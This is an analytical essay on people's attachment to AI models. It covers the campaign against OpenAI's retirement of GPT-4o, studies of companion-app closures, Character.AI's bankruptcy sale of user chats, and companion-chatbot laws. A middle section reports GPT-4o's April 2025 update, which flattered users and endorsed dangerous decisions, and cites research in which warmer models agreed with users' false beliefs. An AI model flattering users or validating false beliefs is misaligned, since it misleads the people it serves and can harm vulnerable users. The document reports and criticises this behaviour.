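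## Why did users want GPT-4o back after a more capable model replaced it?

In August 2025 OpenAI unintentionally ran a crude version of the missing experiment on capability when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a stronger model that many users found colder. Users wrote thousands of posts asking for GPT-4o back.

### From sudden removal to retirement

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a demonstration in which the model laughed at jokes and let people interrupt it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 about the campaign to save the model, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day. *Her* is a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. Users described GPT-4o as relaxed and good at picking up what they had left unsaid, and said it used a lot of emoji.

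| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default model, and most users lose GPT-4o |
| By 10 August 2025 | Altman promises to bring GPT-4o back, and paying users regain it within days |
| Late September 2025 | Users who have selected GPT-4o notice another model answering some of their emotional messages |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
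| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in some business customers' custom versions, which keep it until 3 April |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces that outside developers will lose GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 |

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how ChatGPT's main Reddit forum filled with complaints almost as soon as GPT-5 appeared. They came from people who had lost a work routine or felt they had lost someone. One post with 10,000 upvotes said GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. Altman conceded that removing models so suddenly "was a mistake", and wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

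People missed other general-purpose models too. Five days before GPT-5's release, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models from which Anthropic had just withdrawn three. The event was presumably part joke, since it ended with a "necromantic resurrection ritual".

Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice when it did. It has since given more notice for other models, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model release notes*. Developers who use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) got three months. OpenAI promises them at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and has not explained why it gave half that for GPT-4o.

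Users kept their old conversations, but newer models now continue them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. So someone who had named a companion and talked to it for a year could keep the name and the history, losing only the model.

The campaign has continued after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model. As 量子位 points out, the protesters have gradually asked for less. They first asked for GPT-4o back, then for OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it, and then for its weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group added a fallback request that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not responded by October.

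### The company's reasons and the protesters' case

In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users preferred its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. OpenAI had since used their complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and now let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI said retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

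These are ordinary reasons for ending a product, and OpenAI had tried to replace what people liked about GPT-4o. But the replacements did not last long either. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after it retired GPT-4o.

The protesters disputed what the 0.1% meant. In one petition, they pointed out that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select it. The objection is fair. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% could be 350,000 people a day, if half of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 used it on a given day. Some of them may have picked GPT-4o from habit or for a particular task, so this isn't a count of attached users.

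People who used GPT-4o for work had a practical reason to want it back, apart from any affection for it. They had spent months learning its quirks and building prompts around them, and one creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". A model that is better on average can still disrupt a routine that someone relies on to earn a living.

Others objected to losing the choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A later petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argued that the model had served neurodivergent people as assistive technology and that American disability law should recognise it as such. Users' testimony makes it plausible that GPT-4o helped them, but the argument would be stronger with evidence that newer models help them less. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asked for a simple interface to the old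 models, since continued access for developers is little use to people who can't code.

### What people wrote in the first days

In the most detailed study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and marked it for any of ten themes. About 27% of posts (402) showed relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion. About 13% (192) showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model for work and other tasks. Both attachment and dependency appeared in 6% of posts. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the themes.

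The 13% probably overstates how much people wrote about work. Only 55 posts were coded for productivity and one for relying on the model to make decisions, so most of the 192 posts must have come from another theme. That theme was probably "personal relevance" (143 posts), which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. If so, many of the posts counted as instrumental were also about how the model treated people. The 27% also depends on what Lai counted as attachment. In a third of all posts, people treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and the 27% evidently leaves out some of those posts.

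Some posts closely match the definition of attachment. One user wrote that when they were depressed, the model "brings me comfort and calms me down." Another, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is close to Khan and Blagrove's test of an original against a copy, because Rui's user could keep the name and the old conversations but still felt that the new model was someone else. Others denied that greater ability could make up for the loss, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

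Lai also found that posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% mentioned rights. Anger at OpenAI and grief for a model may therefore be partly separate reactions, and only the grief is evidence of attachment.

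However, the link between choice and rights is less informative than it looks. Lai used word lists to detect both, and counted "choice" and "consent" as rights language. People who complain that they have no option are likely to also demand a choice, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together anyway. The word lists also caught only about a tenth of the posts that human readers identified as complaining about lost choice. Lai calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" of the movement, but posts by people who were already protesting can't show what made them protest.

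*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August. Only six were mainly about how well the models performed. Attachment was the main theme of 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes this difference to culture, theorizing that Japanese users tend to define themselves through relationships and so express loss, while English-speaking users more often respond with protest, irony and jokes.

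That may be right, but Naito did not measure how these people saw themselves, and the two groups could differ in age, in how they used ChatGPT or in what they normally post on X. The coding may also have widened the gap. Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and emotionally ambiguous posts were more common in Japanese. The second coder was a version of GPT-5, the model people were complaining about.

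We can't estimate from either study what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o. Even for English posts about the same event, Lai found attachment in 27% and Naito in 38%, because they searched for different words and defined attachment differently. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. People who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to use the hashtag. Many of the posts were also attempts to persuade, with nearly two in five replies addressed to Altman. Even someone who is really grieving might describe their grief more dramatically when the person who can reverse the decision may be reading.

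### How common is attachment to a general-purpose assistant?

Surveys and usage data cover far more people than the protest did, but they give very different figures.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| British adults who had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| British adults who did so weekly | 8% |
| British adults who did so daily | 4% |
| ChatGPT messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
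| Weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, by OpenAI's estimate | 0.15% |

The British figures come from the survey that Kirk and colleagues carried out before their trial. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have sought company or support from it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a little over a fifth of all the adults surveyed had done so with a general-purpose assistant. These figures measure use rather than attachment, since they would include a person who asked ChatGPT for comfort once after a bad day.

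OpenAI began publishing research on emotional use with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). That October, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. This definition is closer to harmful dependence than to attachment in general, so it might not count a man who talks to ChatGPT every evening and would be miserable without it, but who still sees his friends and goes to work. Outsiders also can't check the estimate, and OpenAI has an interest in a low one.

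The true rate of attachment probably lies between the 0.15% and the 33%, but that range is too wide to be much use. Daily use for company may be the closest proxy in the table, but it doesn't measure distress at losing the assistant. Asking a random sample of users whom they turn to when upset, and how they would feel if their assistant disappeared, would give a better figure.

The 1.9% comes from an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that analysis and reports a separate trial, in which 625 ChatGPT users were asked to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity. Giving up AI for two weeks rather than one day made people slightly less lonely and led them to spend more time with others, partly because they asked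 other people for help with things they would have given to AI.

If most of these users had depended on ChatGPT for company, we might expect them to have felt lonelier without it. But loneliness isn't the same as separation distress, and someone can miss an assistant while seeing more of their friends. People who couldn't face two weeks without AI may also have declined to take part.

A small share of messages can still matter, because some bonds begin with practical tasks. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses the most popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI companions. Some users wore wedding rings, and some grieved when an update changed their companion. Many described relationships that grew out of ordinary use rather than a search for a partner, which fits the idea that a more capable assistant could increase attachment by giving people more reasons to use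 it. However, the study relied on people's own accounts, and it may be easier to say they weren't looking for a relationship than to admit they were. Popular posts are also unlikely to be typical.

### The sycophancy problem and the cost of warmth

GPT-4o's manner had caused trouble before anyone campaigned to bring it back. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost anything users said and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that the replies had been overly supportive and insincere. It explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

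In the first conversation of the British trial, people found the warm versions of Llama more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4. Kirk and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on first impressions will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model after a month.

Warmth can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic...*, tested this by training five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer replies. The original and warmer versions then answered questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as medicine, general facts and conspiracy theories. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

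The models' scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. The researchers also trained some models to be colder, and these did not lose accuracy in the same way. This suggests that warmth rather than the extra training caused the errors.

Steering Llama towards relationship-seeking had also made it more sycophantic, so two quite different methods gave similar results. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models for warmth without also rewarding accuracy, and a developer could try to do both. A good doctor can be kind about a worrying symptom without pretending it is nothing. The experiments show what can happen when a developer pursues warmth alone, as OpenAI more or less did in April 2025.

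OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so some protesters who called it cold may have been reacting mainly to the loss of flattery. For example, a user might find GPT-5 cold if its response predicted that their business plan would lose money, after GPT-4o's response had described the same plan as brilliant.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the complaint by assessing several generations of OpenAI's models, and concludes that their empathy did not change. If that is right, users may have missed GPT-4o's tendency to agree with them, its phrasing or just its familiarity. But a clinical assessment of empathy might not capture what users mean by warmth. The paper also describes the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That is too simple, because people who lost a working routine had a practical complaint.

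Some critics saw the protest itself as a reason to retire the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one of them, Terre, thought GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and pleased people so well that they resisted its removal. The evidence on sycophancy supports the claim about flattery and delusions. But resistance to a model's removal doesn't show that the model is harmful, because people also campaign to save libraries and bus routes that do them good. Whether GPT-4o harmed its users has to be judged by what happened to them, including in the cases now before the courts.

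### Tone, familiarity or choice?

Many people liked GPT-5 less than GPT-4o even though it was a more capable model. This is weaker evidence for the importance of conversational form than it first appears, because OpenAI changed several things on the same day. Users got a different tone, less flattery and a model they weren't used to, and they could no longer choose the old one. Not everyone found GPT-5 more capable, either. Some people found it less creative, and others suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic model selection was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models.

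The shock of a sudden removal can't be the whole explanation. Paying users could choose GPT-4o again within days, and when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove the model again, people protested despite the notice. By then users could also make the newer models warmer. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, which suggests that the majority either found it good enough or had never much minded losing GPT-4o, though ChatGPT's defaults also pushed them towards the newer model. Those who still wanted GPT-4o may have felt that the settings didn't reproduce its manner, or they may have wanted that particular model however well another imitated it.

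The substitutions in September 2025 suggest that some users could recognize GPT-4o by its manner. ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, described the substitutions as a safety measure, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes an explanation that the system might switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional. Some users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that the replies no longer sounded like it. It is unknown how many others read the substitute's replies without noticing, because they would have had nothing to post about.

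Greater capability did not make up for what these users had lost, but that doesn't mean capability doesn't matter. Both models were probably above any capability threshold that attachment requires, so the episode is consistent with the threshold idea but doesn't test it.

A blind trial could test whether people miss GPT-4o for its manner or because it is familiar. Researchers could recruit people who miss it and randomly give them either the old model or a newer one adjusted to sound like it. They would tell half of each group that the model was GPT-4o and the other half that it was the successor. If people felt closer to whichever model was labeled GPT-4o, familiarity and loyalty would explain much of their attachment. If they preferred the real GPT-4o regardless of the label, something in its manner would be hard to copy. Outside researchers can still run this trial through OpenAI's API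 until 14 January 2027, but only with versions from August and November 2024, not the March 2025 version that the protesters' coalition has asked for.

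## What happens when a companion service is restricted, closed or sold?

OpenAI kept ChatGPT running when it withdrew GPT-4o, so people could continue their conversations with another model. Users of Soulmate, an app for AI partners, lost the whole service. They learned at the end of September 2023 that it would close in about a week. Futurism reports that the company behind the app had been sold and was closing it, apparently for business reasons. Users posted memorials on Reddit, and some commissioned portraits of their companions.

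Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. In the days before and after the shutdown, Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions about the loss and how they were coping. Most described it as a literal or metaphorical death. A few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University's iSchool. Many prepared for the end with their companion, and most coped by saving its persona so they could recreate it on another service.

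Banks recruited people through a forum for Soulmate users, so her study can't show how common grief was among all the app's users. Her participants also wrote within days of the closure, when distress was probably at its worst. But the study has one advantage over the evidence from Replika, where some of the anger was about a paid feature. Soulmate's users lost the whole app at once, and many of them described this as losing someone.

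### Moving a companion to another service

Users can copy a companion's name, a description of its personality and a summary of past conversations into another chatbot's instructions. The company keeps the original model's weights, so the new chatbot may use the same facts but phrase things differently.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people on five Reddit forums described the end of a relationship with an AI companion. Many treated the companion as separate from the company's software, and so thought they could rescue it. One wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", a different app. Another had "partially" brought one back on Google's Gemini.

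This is relevant to Khan and Blagrove's test of whether someone is bonded to one particular agent or to a character that can be copied. Most of Banks's participants evidently thought a copy was worth having, but people who try to make a copy may not be satisfied with it. One Reddit user kept loading old conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described being unable to stop.

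Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that uncertainty keeps people in this cycle. In the posts they read, users who thought the change was reversible kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily. If so, a clear ending may be kinder than one that leaves people hoping.

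The evidence for this is fairly weak. People who choose to leave a companion are probably more prepared to lose it than people whose app closes, and those who recover quickly have little reason to post. The paper's summary table also lists repeated attempts at a fix as a common response to every kind of ending, including endings that users chose.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report finding more than 80,000 posts about such endings, which is probably an overestimate. A language model selected the posts. In a test on 500 of them, it flagged 68, and the researchers agreed with 41 of those. It then flagged 28% of the full collection, although the researchers had judged only 10% of their sample relevant. If the same 10% applied to the full collection, about 31,000 posts would be relevant. The conclusions about grief are based on roughly 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand.

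### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI offers conversations with more than 10 million user-created characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide earlier that year after months of intensive conversations with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the platform encouraged emotional dependence and lacked adequate safeguards for vulnerable users. Other families sued too, including some in Texas who said the chatbots had exposed their children to violent and sexual material.

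In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with the Florida mother and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused the harm. On 8 January Kentucky sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state.

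By then the company had restricted its service. On 29 October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat in late November, giving them nearly four weeks' notice. It said it hoped to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" (Fortune, 2025). In the meantime it limited their chats, at first to two hours a day, and planned to lower the limit until the cut-off.

The Kentucky Attorney General's Office points out in its complaint that this was not a complete ban. Minors could still use other parts of the service, including Stories, a new feature for setting up a story with characters. Because the company removed open-ended conversation but kept the characters, researchers could have learned how much of the attraction lay in the conversation itself if they had measured teenagers' attachment before and after the change.

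Some minors may not have been affected. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that signing up with a false age was easy and that young people reportedly still got access.

### What teenagers said about losing access

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about companion chatbots. Some posters saw age restrictions as the loss of something that helped them cope, and wanted time to adjust. Posters also described grief, guilt and obligation, despite knowing that the companion was artificial. Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered Character.AI's restriction "much-needed", but report that several users called it "absolute hell".

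Other teenagers might have welcomed the restriction. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected also describe chatbots displacing friends and interfering with schoolwork. Someone already trying to quit could have found quitting easier when everyone had to stop.

We can't tell from these posts which reaction was more common. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so they were bound to find troubled users. A language model then identified posts that probably came from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of its teenage labels were correct by the study's standard, but the model could not verify anyone's age.

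The age limit makes better evidence possible. In late November 2025, users a month short of 18 lost open-ended chat, while those who had just turned 18 kept it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so comparing their mood, sleep and time with friends over the next few weeks would give a reasonable estimate of the restriction's short-term effects, good and bad. False ages would make the comparison less accurate, and it would not be a good guide to the effects on 13-year-olds, who faced years without access.

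Most of the support Character.AI is known to have offered did not address the loss of a companion. The gradual limit gave teenagers some time to adjust, and Stories gave them something else to do with the characters. In 2026 the company also described measures to direct users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to mental health resources, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Those measures could matter a great deal in an emergency, but a teenager who misses a character every evening may never say anything that triggers them.

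### A bankruptcy and two buyers

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It also said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The restriction on minors may have cost it some revenue, but nothing in the company's explanation suggests that this was the main cause.

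Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims, but not for the app. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports that the company warned the consumer platform would shut down completely if no one bought it. Adult users therefore spent several weeks not knowing whether their characters would survive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this sort of uncertainty makes a loss harder to accept.

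The company announced the results of its auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the consumer platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney won its licence, which is permanent but not exclusive, so the platform's buyer can keep using the same technology.

News reports give several prices for these deals, partly because the figures cover different things. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives enough detail to reconcile them.

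| Reported figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening offer for the platform |
| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid |
| More than $32 million | The same winning bid, including payment in forms other than cash |
| $20 million | Disney's separate bid for the licence and claims |

The court had not approved either Character.AI deal by 6 December, when Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, described the hearing as still to come. Some headlines nonetheless describe Character.AI as already sold. The court moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. If the sale of the platform to Smirks and Pangs falls through, another firm, Immersive Holdings, is entitled to buy it.

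### Who should get the conversations?

The sale of Character.AI includes its users' chat histories. These cover more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or sex, and some had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The company linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and gave risk scores to users it had flagged.

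State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, intervened twice. On 14 October, 40 of them asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo found none of the nine in the standard contract that the company drew up for bidders in November (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The judge had also indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules.

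On 23 November a larger group, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the proposed sale. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists their requests:

- leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale
- attach conditions that protect users
- reject the proposed sale terms, under which the buyer could ignore Character.AI's privacy policies and requests to delete data
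- reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, along with the $350,000 fee it would receive if another bidder won

They also objected that they did not know who owned Smirks and Pangs, which was set up the day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. Later reports identified the owner as Octave Fund I, an investment fund.

The company responded to part of this in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any related data. It also denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs would run the platform and that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

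That partly meets the first request. But a child who gave a false age would count as an adult, and someone who has turned 18 since 2024 may have an adult account that contains conversations from when they were 15. The announcement also includes no requirement that the buyer delete an adult's data on request or refrain from selling it.

The attorneys general and the company's most attached users may want different things. A chat history is a privacy risk, but it also allows a companion to continue under a new owner. Someone who has talked to the same character for three years could be distressed if the court excluded the conversations from the sale, while another user could be horrified if it included them. The court could satisfy both by requiring the buyer to ask each adult before receiving their chats, and by letting everyone download a copy first. This would take time, and the company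 has little of it because it is losing over $8 million a month.

### Ways to soften a loss

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study comparing disruptions across several companion services, distinguishes losing a companion from losing one way of reaching it. For example, when the companion app Talkie was no longer available on Apple devices, people who could reach the same companion another way did not necessarily lose the relationship. This suggests that a company should first try to keep the companion available in some form. When it can't, researchers have tested few of its several other options.

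| Method | Example | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | About a week for Soulmate; 15 days for GPT-4o in 2026 | Users' accounts only; no controlled comparison of notice periods |
| Gradual reduction | Character.AI's falling daily limit for minors | Untested |
| Restoring the old version | Replika and GPT-4o | Experiment with imagined losses |
| Exporting conversations and personas | Soulmate users' copies | Users' accounts, with mixed results |
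| Transfer to a new owner | Character.AI's planned sale | Too early to tell |
| A designed farewell | Prototypes by Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Untested |
| Preserving retired models | Anthropic's commitment | Untested |

Restoring the old version is the remedy with the best evidence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with imagined losses, an offer to restore it reduced mourning but did not remove it. But a company that is closing usually can't afford to keep an old version running.

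Notice seems sensible because it gives people time to say goodbye and save what they want to keep. Soulmate's users had a week's notice and made use of it. But notice may also make some of the distress start earlier, as seems to have happened in the last week of the British trial of warm and cold models. A longer warning could therefore prolong the dread for some people, although presumably few would prefer no warning at all.

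Letting users export their conversations costs a company little and gives them control over something they helped to write. It would suit people who want a keepsake and those who want to move to another service. But it risks encouraging the repeated attempts at revival that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe. A company could reduce that risk by explaining plainly that the file contains a record of the companion and that another model may not sound the same.

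Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose going further and designing companions to end. Their prototype is a small cloud, chosen because clouds form and disperse. When the user makes progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship and reviews what the user has learned. In another version, the companion proposes the ending itself. No one has tested these designs with users, according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum.

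The cloud might help someone who wanted to practise talking to people but hurt someone who wanted company, because a companion that suggests parting could seem to be rejecting them, like the cold companions in De Freitas's experiments. A fair trial would compare the designed farewell with a plain notice and follow people for several months, since a moving goodbye could feel better on the day without making the loss easier later.

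In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a retired model back, but users can't talk to weights in storage, so keeping them does little for someone grieving now and may even prolong the hope of a reunion. The commitment also depends on the company's survival. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but a year after it restricted minors' chats, its users' conversations were part of a bankruptcy auction.

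## Do the laws on companion chatbots fit the evidence?

Italy used data-protection law against Replika. In May 2026, the European Union still had no rules written specifically for AI companions, and Negreiro and Anaç (2026) listed the general laws that might apply. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, China's rules had taken effect, and the European Commission had proposed its own. Some rules make companies tell users that they are talking to a machine. Others cover emergencies and the protection of children, and the newest limit how friendly a chatbot may act.

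Many more people seek company from general-purpose assistants than from companion apps, so a law that covers Replika but not ChatGPT would leave out many of them.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach general-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | In force since 2019 | Yes, but only if a bot deceives people to make a sale or influence a vote |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Only if they behave like companions |
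| California's SB 243 | In force | Probably |
| Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Take effect in 2027 | Probably |
| New York's S9051B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Probably |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Yes, if minors can use them |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Mostly not |

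The answers depend on how each law defines a companion chatbot. California's definition rests partly on whether the chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). ChatGPT arguably fits, regardless of what OpenAI designed it for. The laws in the five states listed together cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

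China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, 2026). When China published its draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that much would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether the rules cover a work assistant that somebody uses for comfort every night.

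### Telling people it is a machine

California's bot law of 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A companion chatbot that says openly that it is a machine doesn't break this law, however attached its users become.

The newer laws also require reminders. New York's 2025 law makes companion services tell users at least once every three hours that the companion is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*). California requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break (LegiScan, *CA SB243*).

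Such reminders should weaken attachment if it rests on a mistake about what the chatbot is. In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, who had earlier studied dependence on Replika, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that it usually doesn't. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their article as an opinion paper. It reports no new experiment, but argues from earlier research that reminders could fail or do harm in several ways:

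- People in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway.
- Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them. Since confiding tends to increase closeness, a reminder might strengthen the bond.
- A reminder may sadden people who get support from a chatbot but wish it were human, especially if they feel they have no one else.
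- In the most extreme case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

The history of chatbots strongly supports the first point. Linda Julien missed Julia and Tine Wagner grieved for her Replika, though both knew they had been talking to a program. The second point is more doubtful. In Annabell Ho's study, people told a partner they believed was a chatbot about as much as they told a person, and the students in Kleinert's experiment wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. The warning about suicide is based on very few cases, and nobody can know whether a reminder would have made any difference in those cases.

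There is a reasonable case for reminders, because some users are confused. Barry changed his mind about whether Julia was real, and Laura, the student with a virtual boyfriend, took months to accept that no real person was replying. Students in Kleinert's study also felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, but they were told this before a short exercise with a stranger. Someone who has talked to a companion for a year learns nothing new from being told the same thing. People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change how they feel.

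The three-hour interval is hard to defend on the evidence. Participants in the British trial talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes a day, and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations still grew over the month. A person who says good night to a companion every evening could become very attached without triggering a three-hour reminder. Some states also require a notice at the start of a conversation, which would at least reach that person.

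California's reminder includes a statement that the chatbot is artificial and a suggestion to take a break. The suggestion might help even if the statement doesn't. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to get one message, the other or neither, then tracking their separation distress for several months. It would have to run the trial outside New York, where leaving out the reminder is illegal.

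### What a chatbot must do in an emergency

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws as they stood on 1 September. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and for referring those users to help. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

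The required procedures vary. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law calls for clinical expertise to guide the chatbot's response when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. When a user's life is in danger, China requires companies to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

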